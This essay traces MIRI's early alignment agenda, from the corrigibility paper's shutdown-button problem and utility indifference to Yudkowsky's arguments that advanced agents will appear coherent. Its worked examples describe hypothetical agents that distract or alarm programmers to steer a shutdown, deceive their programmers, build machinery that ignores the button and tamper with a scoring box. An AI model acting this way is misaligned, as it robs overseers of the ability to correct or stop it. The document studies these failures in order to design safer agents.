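To introduce logical uncertainty, the agenda describes a box containing an elaborate Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can't be sure where the ball will come out. Someone with a complete blueprint may not know either, because tracing the ball's path would take too long. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so it doesn't allow for the second person's uncertainty.

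Researchers usually study logical uncertainty by assigning probabilities to sentences of formal logic, such as one that is true exactly when the ball comes out of the top chute. The probabilities are normally required to correspond to a distribution over complete and consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence as true or false. A limited reasoner can't meet this requirement, so the agenda included the questions of how to approximate it and what probabilities to start from. Marcus Hutter and three co-authors had proposed an attractive starting point in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computer could even approximate it. In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* reported a major breakthrough on logical uncertainty.

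Any reasoner with limited computing power has this problem, including a program that only checks mathematics and has no preferences about the world.

Vingean reflection is the tiling agents paper's problem of how an agent can decide whether to trust a more capable successor. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with games in the Stanford talk that MIRI published. A tic-tac-toe program can check a new version of itself by working through every possible game, but this is feasible only if the new version is no smarter than the old one. Nobody can predict each move of a chess program that plays better than they do, though they can predict that it will beat them. Similarly, an agent needs abstract grounds for trusting a smarter successor, because it can't predict each of the successor's actions.

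The tiling agents paper had used Löb's theorem to show why an agent that relies on formal proof can't simply trust a successor that reasons as it does. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein traced this obstacle to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. They acknowledged that the difficulty might look like an artifact of formal logic, but said that many such obstacles had reappeared in early probabilistic versions of the problem.

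Here too, the utility function is optional, because the obstacle comes from the agent's demand for proof.

### The shutdown problem

An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues added that a corrigible agent must not deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must keep these properties when it modifies itself or builds other agents. They expected most agents to lack corrigibility by default, because of the drives toward self-preservation and goal protection that Omohundro had described.

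"Corrigibility" (2015) advised against simply adding penalties for deception. A penalized agent would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, and might look for a form of deception that their definition didn't cover. The paper compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

The paper concentrates on a small test case called the shutdown problem. An agent acts, then its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and then the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function *U*_N for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and a second function, *U*_S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function that meets five conditions:

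- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause one.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it maximizes *U*_N.

The obvious combination is to use *U*_N if nobody presses the button and *U*_S if somebody does. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, and here the choice of scale changes the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 if it continues, and the programmers have a 40% chance of pressing the button. For a cost of 1 to its normal work, the agent can distract them, which reduces the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. The table gives the expected utility of each choice:

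| Agent's choice | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 1 | Shutdown worth 20 | Shutdown worth 1, plus compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 40% | 6.4 | 14 | 10 |
| Distract them | 10% | 8.2 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Alarm them | 90% | 1.8 | 18.9 | 9 |

If shutdown is worth only 1 to the agent, it distracts the programmers so that it can keep working. If shutdown is worth 20, it alarms them, and the authors warned that such an agent might do deliberate harm to get someone to press the button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) considers this risk a major challenge for proposals to build AIs that want to shut down, but argues that it is less serious than it looks, partly because an AI with access to its own button would press it.

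Making shutdown worth exactly 10 would remove both incentives in this example. But if the agent then won a lottery and could do much more, continuing would be worth more than 10, and the agent would again have a reason to prevent shutdown. The value assigned to shutdown therefore has to change with the agent's prospects.

Armstrong had proposed a method for this. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. The AI would normally try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues applied a variant of his method to the shutdown button. Yudkowsky later wrote the balancing term as θ. If *a* is the agent's first action, the combined utility is:

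*U* = *U*_N if nobody presses the button

*U* = *U*_S + θ(*a*) if somebody does

θ(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*]

The term θ adds the utility the agent could have expected from continuing and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. If the agent leaves the programmers alone, θ is 10 − 1 = 9, so a button press is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as no press. If it distracts or alarms them, θ is 8 and the outcome is worth 9 with or without a press, so leaving them alone is now the best choice. After a press, θ is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent follows *U*_S and shuts down.

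For any action, the agent's expected utility is then:

E[*U* | *a*] = P(no press) × E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] + P(press) × (E[*U*_S | press, *a*] + θ(*a*))

By the definition of θ, the expression in the last bracket equals E[*U*_N | no press, *a*]. The two probabilities add up to 1, which leaves:

E[*U* | *a*] = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*]

The agent's first action no longer depends on the chance of a press or on *U*_S. The agent chooses exactly as a *U*_N-maximizer would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

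This removes the incentive to interfere, but also any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Making the machinery stop when someone presses the button would reduce the value of the agent's work from 10 to 9.99. If the machinery kept running instead, a shutdown would be disastrous, with a *U*_S of −1,000 instead of 1. With machinery that stops, the compensation θ is 8.99 and the total after a shutdown is 9.99. With machinery that keeps running, θ rises to 1,010 and the total is 10. The agent chooses the machinery that keeps running, for a gain of 0.01, because the compensation fully offsets the disaster.

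Yudkowsky's formula in the Stanford talk defines θ as a single number, whereas this proof requires it to vary with the agent's action. If θ stayed at 9, the disobedient machinery would have an expected utility of about −390, and the agent would choose the obedient machinery. But a fixed θ would no longer be balanced as soon as the agent won the lottery.

The compensated agent also has a strange reason to press the button itself. In an example from *Corrigibility*, *U*_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin has an expected utility of 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent calculates *U*_N on the assumption that the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, that means the coin landed heads. It therefore values this plan at 10 and builds the arm, even though shutting down after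 tails can't change how the coin landed. The paper suggests that a different way of calculating "what would happen" might fix this, which links the problem to the agenda's work on decision theory.

All of this assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. A maximizer puts every prospect on one scale, so it must trade off finishing its work against shutting down safely at some rate, and any difference in expected utility, however small, determines what it does. If it expects even slightly more utility from one than from the other, it has a reason to interfere with the button. If it expects exactly the same utility from both, it still won't give up a hundredth of a point of utility to keep the button working. *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* describes the paper's results as straightforward consequences of expected-utility maximization.

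A satisficer with a threshold of 6 could leave the programmers alone in the first version of the table, since 6.4 is good enough, but it could also distract them, so it isn't safe either. The authors agreed that it is easy to write a simple program that stops when someone presses a button, without comparing the value of stopping and continuing. But almost any more capable planner might notice that shutdown would interfere with its goal. This worry applies even to planners that don't maximize, although only maximizers need an exact balance.

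Soares and colleagues explicitly defined the rational agents in their analysis as von Neumann–Morgenstern expected-utility maximizers. They suggested that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximization, though they didn't know what could replace it. The coherence argument matters more to this problem than to the agenda's other topics. If advanced AIs will behave like maximizers whatever their designers intend, a safe design that doesn't maximize utility may turn into one that does. But if the argument fails, the paper's results may be a reason to build something other than a maximizer.

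### Value specification

An agent that reliably pursues its goals and accepts correction still needs good goals. The agenda describes a hypothetical superintelligent system that cures cancer by stealing resources, filling the biosphere with laboratories and kidnapping people for experiments. The designers wanted it to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but they couldn't write down everything that "bad" covers. The system might understand what they meant and still not act on it. Soares and Fallenstein compared this to people who use contraceptives even though they know that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction.

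Early AI-risk researchers proposed that the agent learn its operators' values from examples, much as programs learn to recognize cats from labeled pictures. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares discusses ways to do this and how they might fail. Suppose the training examples label happy people as good and needless suffering as bad. The simplest pattern that fits them may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, so the agent might fill the world with smiling mechanical figures. Ideally, it would notice that its examples never distinguished people from such figures, and ask its operators whether the difference matters. It would also need to know which distinctions were worth asking about, so that it didn't ask about irrelevant ones, such as whether there was a breeze.

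The agenda considers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they act by assuming that they maximize a reward. This simplifying assumption is about the human rather than the learner. A learner can mistake mechanical figures for people whether or not it maximizes anything, although the mistake does more damage if the learner then searches hard for the highest-scoring outcome.

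### Why these problems

Soares and Fallenstein gave four criteria for choosing topics:

- Tractable: researchers could make progress immediately, without waiting for an advanced AI to study.
- Uncrowded: few people were working on the problem, and ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it. The authors left out program verification because it already had an active research community.
- Focused: a solution would help with designing aligned systems in particular, and not just intelligent ones.
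- Unsafe to delegate: people couldn't leave the problem to an earlier AI. An AI could help to improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor, but an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers couldn't safely work on corrigibility.

The authors admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty looked more like general AI theory than alignment research. They accepted that progress on these topics might help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but expected it to help much more with aligned ones.

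Soares and Fallenstein defended their idealized methods by comparison with computer chess. They wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last. In 1950 Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible games. The tree is far too large for any computer to search, but the idea gave programmers a way to think about practical chess programs. One of these, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997.

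Chess was a favorable case because it has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning, whereas the researchers were still trying to define what it would mean for an agent to do well in the real world. They acknowledged that in many fields application had come before theory, but argued that theory should come first here because the stakes were so high.

Soares developed the case in "MIRI's Approach," an essay that MIRI (2015) published in July. He wrote that the institute chose problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. With a computer the size of Jupiter, for example, a programmer could in principle solve computer vision by brute force. Given a box that displayed questions about pictures and scored the answers, a program could consider every hypothesis about the box and choose the answers likely to score best. The box would have to be indestructible,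 or the program's best plan might be to open it and change the score. But even with that computer, nobody could write a program to fill the universe with diamond. Soares concluded that researchers were missing basic ideas as well as computing power.

His argument that testing would not be enough relied on a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the algorithm's solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the simulation included radio waves. The algorithm had no preferences that could be consistent or inconsistent, so the example supports a concern about any kind of powerful search.

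Soares also named successes, including Alan Turing's theory of computation and Andrei Kolmogorov's foundations for probability. These examples are limited evidence because a list of successes doesn't show how often such projects fail.

Soares also posted the essay, *MIRI's Approach*, on LessWrong under his username, So8res (2015), where it drew objections based on machine learning practice. Jacob Cannell argued that modern AI consisted of approximations too complicated to analyze formally, so researchers compare them by experiment. He suggested testing safety on a population of perhaps a hundred childlike AIs and keeping the safest designs as the AIs grew more capable. Another commenter replied that people would still need a way to show that safety at a small scale would persist at a larger one.

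Soares's own answer drew on the history of expert systems. In the 1970s, these systems had also relied on masses of special rules, and their designers could have concluded that nothing simpler was possible. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, a general method that replaced a whole class of those rules. Cannell objected that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now displacing them almost everywhere.

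Kaj Sotala, another commenter, questioned the assumption of unlimited computing power. An agent like AIXI can work with a single, complete model of the world, so it makes sense to ask what happens to "carbon" when that model changes. A real system would have to switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and would build the detailed ones to serve goals already defined in terms of the rough ones. Sotala thought that anyone building a general AI would have to solve this version of the problem, probably by experiment. If so, ontology identification fails the agenda's requirement that a problem be one ordinary AI research would not solve.

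Soares asked whether Cannell expected a future programmer to admit not knowing how an AI modeled the world, since the AI was just a big neural network that had trained for a long time. Cannell expected programmers to understand their networks in some detail. AI then advanced through large neural networks, without the theory Soares wanted or the understanding Cannell expected. Soares and Fallenstein had allowed that poorly understood systems might become superintelligent. The success of neural networks doesn't test their claim that people would then be unlikely to succeed in aligning those systems.

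### Where the coherence theorems appear

None of these reasons is a coherence theorem. The agenda doesn't mention money pumps or Dutch books, and it doesn't cite von Neumann and Morgenstern or Savage. It cites Abraham Wald only in a list of people who had studied decision theory, without mentioning his complete class theorem. It uses the word "coherent" to describe probabilities for logical sentences. The agenda presents expected-utility maximization as the obvious first definition of good decision-making, then shows that this definition is incomplete. It cites Omohundro for the claims that more resources help with nearly any goal and that agents tend to preserve their preferences, but not for his argument that AIs will become rational economic agents.

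The decision theory papers and *Corrigibility* cite von Neumann and Morgenstern, but only to specify the agents they discuss. None of them argues that real AIs will resemble those agents. "MIRI's Approach" doesn't use the theorems. Its closest remark is in a note, where Soares says that a system will have a hard time steering the future unless it does something like modeling the world, predicting outcomes and ranking them. That is a claim about what effective planning requires, and an agent could do all three with inconsistent preferences.

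MIRI gave a different reason for working on ideal agents. Its online overview of the papers, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, says that little was known about the design of future AI systems, so the researchers concentrated on basic concepts likely to be useful whatever the design. The coherence argument would have supported this choice, because it makes a prediction about advanced AIs of every design, but the overview cites only the lack of knowledge about future systems.

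Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, put the coherence argument first when he explained MIRI's work at Stanford in May 2016. He may have had it in mind all along, and the agenda may have left it out because it seemed too familiar to repeat. The omission shows that MIRI's researchers could present their work to outsiders without the argument, not that they doubted it. The agenda states explicitly that the problems in decision theory do not depend on how an agent's preferences are encoded, but it makes no such statement about the shutdown problem.

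## 2015–2017: The argument that advanced AI will be efficient relative to us

The 2014 agenda left out the coherence argument, but Yudkowsky soon set it out in detail. By the end of 2015 he was writing short, linked articles for Arbital that defined the terms he used for advanced AI. In several of them he considered when a person can reasonably expect a system smarter than any human to make a mistake. He answered that it depends on whether the system could have foreseen the mistake too, and he based his case for coherence on that answer.

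### Efficient prices and efficient agents

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to a person, within some domain, if it never makes an error that the person can systematically predict in advance. The definition covers both beliefs and strategy:

- Epistemic efficiency: the person can't predict in which direction the agent's estimates will be wrong.
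- Instrumental efficiency: by the agent's own preferences, its strategy does at least as well as the best one the person can think of.

An efficient agent can still be wrong. A superintelligent AI won't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if astronomers had good reason to expect it to overestimate the number by 10%, the AI could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate. The astronomers can't predict the direction of its remaining errors. Yudkowsky called an agent simply "efficient" if it meets both conditions in every domain, relative to all of humanity.

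Yudkowsky modeled the first condition on the stock market. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, the prices of heavily traded shares already reflect what traders know. Prices can be badly wrong and may later fall sharply, but nobody can reliably predict a 10% change in a large American company's share price over a month. Economists who accept this doubt apparent exceptions. If a simple strategy of selling options makes steady money, they suspect that it will one day lose all of that money. Yudkowsky thought people should be at least as skeptical of anyone who claims to improve on an efficient agent's estimates.

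Yudkowsky used chess to illustrate the second condition, which concerns strategy, because a market sets prices and doesn't choose between plans. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million to create a market that would design a nuclear power plant at least as well as any human could. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess program from 1985 with one from 2015. A fairly strong amateur might beat the older program and notice its habits, such as moving its queen more often than it needed to. The amateur would find no such habits in the newer program, and could explain its moves only by saying that they made winning likely. If the newer program made a move that looked bad, the amateur should conclude that the move was better than it looked.

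Yudkowsky didn't think chess programs were yet efficient relative to humanity as a whole. They played far better than any human, but a grandmaster with hours to study a position might still find an improvement. He knew of no agent that met the second condition outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe.

He used the idea mainly to reject bad predictions. Suppose someone predicts that an AI that wants paperclips will trade with humans, because trade would bring it a million paperclips. If a listener can think of a plan that would bring it two million, the prediction is probably wrong. The AI may not use the listener's plan either, since it may have a better one. If it does trade, either the listener's plan had a hidden flaw or trade was worth more than anyone thought.

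The time-machine article illustrates this with an imagined device that looks ahead to see how many paperclips each possible output would lead to, then produces the output that leads to the most. People who picture this device rather than a mind are less tempted to imagine persuading it that humans are useful. Yudkowsky warned that the picture exaggerates what a real AI could do, since the device could break any code by looking up the answer.

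### Why corporations don't qualify

Some people say that corporations are already superintelligences and are at least as great a threat as AI. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* accepts that a corporation can far outperform an individual on work that many people can do in parallel. On other tasks, a corporation performs no better than a highly capable human and sometimes worse.

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison mainly because outsiders can often see a corporation's mistakes. Share prices commonly rise as soon as a company fires its chief executive or reverses another decision that investors had considered a mistake for years. A trader who notices that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which raises the price. But a trader who notices that a chief executive is incompetent can't similarly profit from correcting the error, so it persists. If corporations were instrumentally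 efficient, anyone could get the best nuclear plant humans can imagine by writing a contract that paid a company to build it.

Corporations also fit the coherence argument poorly. They compete to survive and employ people to find waste, yet they keep making mistakes that outsiders can see. Pressure to perform well evidently doesn't remove a visible error unless somebody has the power and the incentive to fix it. Yudkowsky could reply that an advanced AI might be able to redesign its own thinking, which a corporation can't do.

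### From efficiency to apparent coherence

Arbital's article on why "sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent" applies the same reasoning to the taxi rides and the switch. One can set out its argument as four premises:

1. An agent that violates the coherence constraints will sometimes lose something by its own standards.
2. Strong and general optimization removes losses that are cheap to detect and avoid.
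3. If humans can predict a particular loss in advance, a sufficiently advanced agent can detect it cheaply too.
4. If humans can't predict any particular violation, they should model the agent as coherent.

Humans should therefore model a sufficiently optimized agent as coherent, and so as an expected-utility maximizer. This conclusion describes how the agent looks to humans and leaves open how it works. A chess program that searches millions of positions and one that relies on a trained network both look to an amateur like players trying to win. Omohundro had made the stronger claim that an AI would write down its utility function.

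The first premise relies on money-pump arguments, which have gaps that Gustafsson and Thornley later described. For the second, Yudkowsky listed several things that could do the optimizing. An agent might notice that it had spent $150 on taxis and ended up where it started, and change its habits. Its programmers might object to paying for the rides. A training process might reinforce behavior that wasted less money, or a selection process might favor agents that wasted less. Because none of these requires anyone to know a coherence theorem, the argument is broader than Omohundro's, which relied on the AI or its designers to seek out inconsistencies deliberately.

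However, each kind of pressure removes only behavior that counts as a loss by its own standard. Suppose a company trains a booking program on single taxi rides and scores each ride by whether the customer wanted to go. Training would leave circular preferences in place, because every ride in the circle would get full marks and no score would cover the whole journey. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his argument would have a loophole if a method of optimization produced a highly capable agent but did not remove some kind of incoherence, and the agent itself also tolerated that incoherence.

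The third premise limits the conclusion to mistakes that humans can foresee, because no real agent can be perfectly coherent. Under the laws of probability, two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either one is on its own. Suppose an AI gives a mathematical statement, A, a 30% chance of being true. Someone then asks how likely it is that A and a second statement, B, are both true. B is a useful step toward proving A, so thinking about B makes the AI more confident in A, and it answers 40%. Its two answers together break the rule, even though it has learned nothing new about the outside world. To avoid every such inconsistency, it would have to think of every relevant B in advance.

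Yudkowsky saw two ways to rescue the argument. The first is to claim that advanced agents will, as far as humans can tell, strictly obey the rules of some theory of rationality for agents with limited computing power. He found this plausible but admitted that nobody had such a theory. It would need an account of logical uncertainty, which was one of the agenda's open problems, so this version of the coherence argument couldn't be used to support MIRI's research until that research had produced such an account. The second is to claim only that humans won't be able to predict any specific, large violation of coherence. Yudkowsky thought practical conclusions should rest on this weaker claim.

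A reader of the efficiency article offered a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The reader assumed that an AI corrects any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is better than humans at predicting its own errors. If humans could predict one of its errors, it could predict the error too and would already have corrected it. The second assumption nearly assumes the conclusion, and it may be false even of a very intelligent system. Developers who can run a thousand copies of an AI from the same starting point might see all of them make the same mistake, while a single copy might have no access to those results.

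Yudkowsky described the fourth premise as an implicit step. He saw no relevant case in which it failed but granted that one might exist. An observer can be sure that an AI is inconsistent somewhere without knowing where, just as an investor can be sure that some shares are overpriced without knowing which. Treating the AI as coherent is then a sensible way to predict particular choices. It is less suitable for a safety design that needs exact maximization, like the compensated shutdown button, where the agent's choice depended on a hundredth of a point.

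AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that the arguments suggest some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, but don't imply that it must be coherent or goal-directed. Yudkowsky's second and third premises require stronger pressure, enough to remove every costly violation that a human could foresee.

### Asimov's laws and Q-learning

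Yudkowsky presented the argument to a wider audience in his 2016 Stanford talk, which MIRI published. He began with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Yudkowsky cited the AI researcher Peter Norvig's point that the other laws would never matter, because there is always some tiny chance of harm to someone. A robot that followed the first law strictly might stop people from crossing the street.

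Yudkowsky then said the truly basic reason for setting the laws aside was that they are not a utility function. He used the taxi rides, the hospital budget and the gambles to explain why an agent needs one.

Those examples don't rule out Asimov's laws. Imagine a robot that compares its options first by the chance that a human comes to harm, and considers whether it is obeying orders only to break ties. Its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, because no improvement in obedience can make up for even the smallest extra chance of harm. Continuity is the axiom for which Gustafsson found no fully compelling money pump. The robot would neither ride in circles nor pay twice to move the switch. It would be useless for the reason Norvig gave, but so would a robot with a utility of 1 if no human ever came to harm and 0 otherwise, because the problem is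 what the first law requires.

After presenting the gambles, Yudkowsky concluded that coherence justifies using utility functions to talk about advanced agents, "rather than framing our discussion in terms of Q-learning" or other kinds of policy reinforcement. This is the period's most direct statement connecting the theorems to MIRI's neglect of learning algorithms.

After each step, a Q-learning program adjusts *Q*(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the future reward from action *a* in situation *s*:

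*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, and the term with "max" is its highest estimate for the next situation, *s*′. The number α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a program learns in this way to travel between the three cities, and its only reward is money. Each taxi ride costs it 50, and staying put costs nothing. After enough trials it stays where it is, as Yudkowsky's second premise predicts. Now suppose the designers also give it a reward of 60 for every ride to the next city in the circle. Each ride then has a net reward of 10. If γ is 0.9, riding forever is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100, so the program learns to ride in circles.

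Both programs maximize their expected reward. In simple settings like this one, with enough trials, Q-learning is a way to produce a maximizer, not an alternative to maximization. The two programs behave differently because their designers rewarded them differently, and we can't tell from the coherence argument which reward the designers chose. The second program makes no mistake by the standard it was trained on when it spends $50 a ride. Whether an observer calls this spending incoherent depends on what they allow the program to have preferences about.

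So the argument justifies part of what Yudkowsky wanted. An observer who knows a very capable agent's goal can often predict what it will do without knowing its algorithm. The amateur can predict the chess program this way because its programmers built it to win a game with fixed rules. But developers who train an AI on rewards may not know what goal it ends up with. A robot trained to fill a cauldron might end up pursuing a certain water level, a certain sensor reading or the approval of the person watching. Each of these goals is coherent, and each would lead the robot to do something different if the sensor broke. To find out which goal it has, researchers would need to study its training or the trained system itself. The argument also doesn't cover an AI that is still visibly incoherent, whose behavior may depend on the quirks of its training.

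Yudkowsky knew that training could produce agents with goals of their own. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that clever algorithms running on 10,000 graphics processors might optimize a system until agent-like processes formed inside it, much as natural selection worked on DNA and produced humans. His preference for utility functions in the talk was therefore a judgment about which description was more useful.

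The remark is limited evidence about MIRI's motives, because it defends a way of talking about future AI and doesn't mention how the researchers had chosen their problems.

### Measuring side effects

The talk's next example shows how the utility-function vocabulary worked in practice. The cauldron-filling robot floods the workshop because its utility function doesn't mention floods. Yudkowsky suggested subtracting a penalty for the robot's impact on the world:

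*U* = 1 − impact if the cauldron is full

*U* = 0 − impact if it is empty

The designers then have to define impact, perhaps as the number of things in the robot's model of the world that an action disturbs. This measure fails once the robot learns Newton's law of gravitation, which implies that moving any object also moves every other object slightly. Yudkowsky estimated that his hand was accelerating the moon by about 10⁻³⁰ meters per second squared. Every action then gets the same penalty, much as in Yudkowsky's 2008 example of the spinning hard drive, so the penalty no longer affects the robot's choice.

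A better measure adds up how far each thing in the model ends up from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing:

impact(*a*) = Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ(*a*) − *x*ᵢ(nothing)|

In this formula, *x*ᵢ(*a*) is the value of the *i*th variable after action *a*. Yudkowsky found several problems with it. A robot that cured a patient's cancer would have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway, so that the number of deaths stayed the same. Weather is chaotic, so almost any action may change next year's weather completely. Since every air molecule will end up somewhere different whatever the robot does, the formula gives the robot no reason not to rearrange the atmosphere to suit itself. The robot would also have a reason to make people think it had done nothing.

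A trained system would have these problems too if its developers used the same formula as a reward and it became good at earning that reward. For these problems, it makes little difference whether we describe the system in terms of utility or learning.

### What counts as sufficiently optimized

These arguments apply only to agents that are "sufficiently optimized," and Yudkowsky did not assume that dangerous AIs would be. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015), published on Arbital, gives two reasons to expect that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have undergone strong and general optimization. The practical ways to make a powerful AI tend to involve such optimization, and a powerful AI would be likely to optimize itself. Either reason would be enough, so an AI would be an exception only if neither applied to it.

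Yudkowsky put the probability at 75%. That is the same as the chance that at least one of two independent reasons is right, if each has an even chance. The estimate is much more cautious than one would expect from an argument presented as a consequence of theorems, and it leaves a one-in-four chance that the first powerful AIs would not meet the argument's main condition.

The main exception is an AI that gets its power from a vast amount of computation. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an organization that runs well-understood algorithms, something like deep learning, on a cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's. The resulting AI can build nanotechnology and predict how proteins fold. Its makers watch it continuously and don't let it modify itself. Yudkowsky thought such an AI might keep incoherent habits that humans could predict.

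He also thought that an AI of this kind would make large classes of alignment problems much simpler, including ontology identification and the stability of an AI's goals under self-modification. Both problems were prominent in MIRI's agenda, and their difficulty depended partly on the assumption that an AI would redesign itself. MIRI had several reasons for not concentrating on the simpler case, including that nobody knew whether an AI without the benefits of self-improvement could be the first to reach an important level of capability. This concern was a guess about competition between developers and didn't depend on any coherence theorem.

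Keeping an AI in this category might also be difficult because, as Omohundro had argued, an AI that can't edit its own code can build other systems instead. Yudkowsky compared this to humans, who can't rewrite their brains but invented calculators. He thought an AI's supervisors might miss some cases.

In the comments on the article, one participant questioned whether self-modification was a special category. The commenter noted that AI researchers already use powerful software in their work, and that at some stage human help will stop being useful. The commenter argued that if people have aligned one year's AI, using it to help design the next year's need not make alignment much harder. A second commenter replied that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had managed some self-improvement but left every problem of control to Lenat. This commenter expected AIs that create other AIs to be no help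 with alignment. The first commenter found that too strong, but agreed that alignment might be harder than capability to check by experiment.

The reply also addressed neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to reduce the network's errors. According to the reply, this can be called self-improvement, but it doesn't change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it. By that standard, the large networks that later came to dominate AI would fit the exception, unless they took over the design of their successors. Yet gradient descent is also a strong form of optimization, and Yudkowsky had listed the reinforcement of policies among the pressures that remove incoherence. The same system could therefore count as an exception under one article and a typical case under another. Later readers had similar trouble with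 the word "optimized." One noted that Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route, is both known and already highly optimized for its task.

### Other ways the argument could fail

Yudkowsky's article on coherence lists further exceptions. Some incoherence may do the agent no harm. An AI might prefer red wallpaper to blue, blue to green and green to red, but never spend anything to change the color. Humans might be able to predict these preferences, but nobody could use them to make the AI lose anything it values, and the AI would have no reason to spend even a little computing time removing them.

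The range of possible minds is also very large. Yudkowsky thought it highly probable that at least some designs for capable and stable systems would systematically depart from the standard theory in ways humans could see. The coherence argument therefore describes a default, and a designer who wanted a different kind of system could look for one, even if no one is likely to build it.

There might even be a better theory than probability and expected utility that people haven't found because they haven't been looking for long. Yudkowsky replied that this possibility alone doesn't help anyone predict what an AI will do. To foresee a specific inconsistency, a person would need to know the better theory, and the theory would have to recommend something equivalent to riding in circles. He added that following the existing theory exactly would take too much computation, so any advanced agent would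 need some approximation, and nobody knew what the best one would look like.

He wrote that someone who thinks the argument is very probably right shouldn't describe advanced AIs as making visible mistakes in probability or decision-making. Someone less certain should allow that a deliberately incoherent AI might be possible, if incoherence turned out to be useful for safety. Building one would be hard because its designers would have to resist both the pressures that produced the AI and any it later applied to itself.

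Even so, Yudkowsky wrote that the assumption of coherence should not be a "load bearing premise" of a safety method unless the method had other safeguards, because the method should not fail catastrophically if there is some unknown alternative to decision theory. This advice also applies to MIRI's own proposals, including the compensated shutdown button, which might fail in an agent that only roughly maximizes expected utility. The warning gives researchers a reason to study maximizers as one important case, but it is hard to reconcile with treating them as the only case worth studying.

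### Whether arguments about risk need efficiency

A commenter on the efficiency article raised a more general objection. They had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that relied on epistemic efficiency. People usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and the commenter saw no sudden change in the safety problem when a system becomes smarter in every way. They thought efficiency would be enough for many interesting things to happen, but that almost all of those things could happen without it.

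The same commenter thought that Yudkowsky's argument about corporations missed the point of the comparison. People can ask how to align a corporation with their values whether or not it is efficient, and a good answer might also be useful for AI. The commenter considered alignment much more important for AI than for organizations, but said this had nothing to do with whether corporations were efficient.

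A reply defended efficiency as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, and as a quick answer to people who predict that a very intelligent AI will overlook an obvious plan. It conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption" for the conclusions people draw from it. It also argued that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain can't be important, because it can't even play superhuman chess. That conflicts with the article's example, in which chess programs in 2015 played far better than any human but weren't yet efficient relative to humanity.

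Arbital's list of advanced-agent properties supports the objection. According to Arbital, an AI that is efficient relative to human civilization can use any tactic that a human can think of, but a less capable AI might still resist being switched off. It would only need to know that it runs on a computer with an off switch and be able to plan backward from its goals across different kinds of problems. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can combine the two skills to build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. A system that could make such connections might work out why the switch mattered while still making many mistakes that humans could predict.

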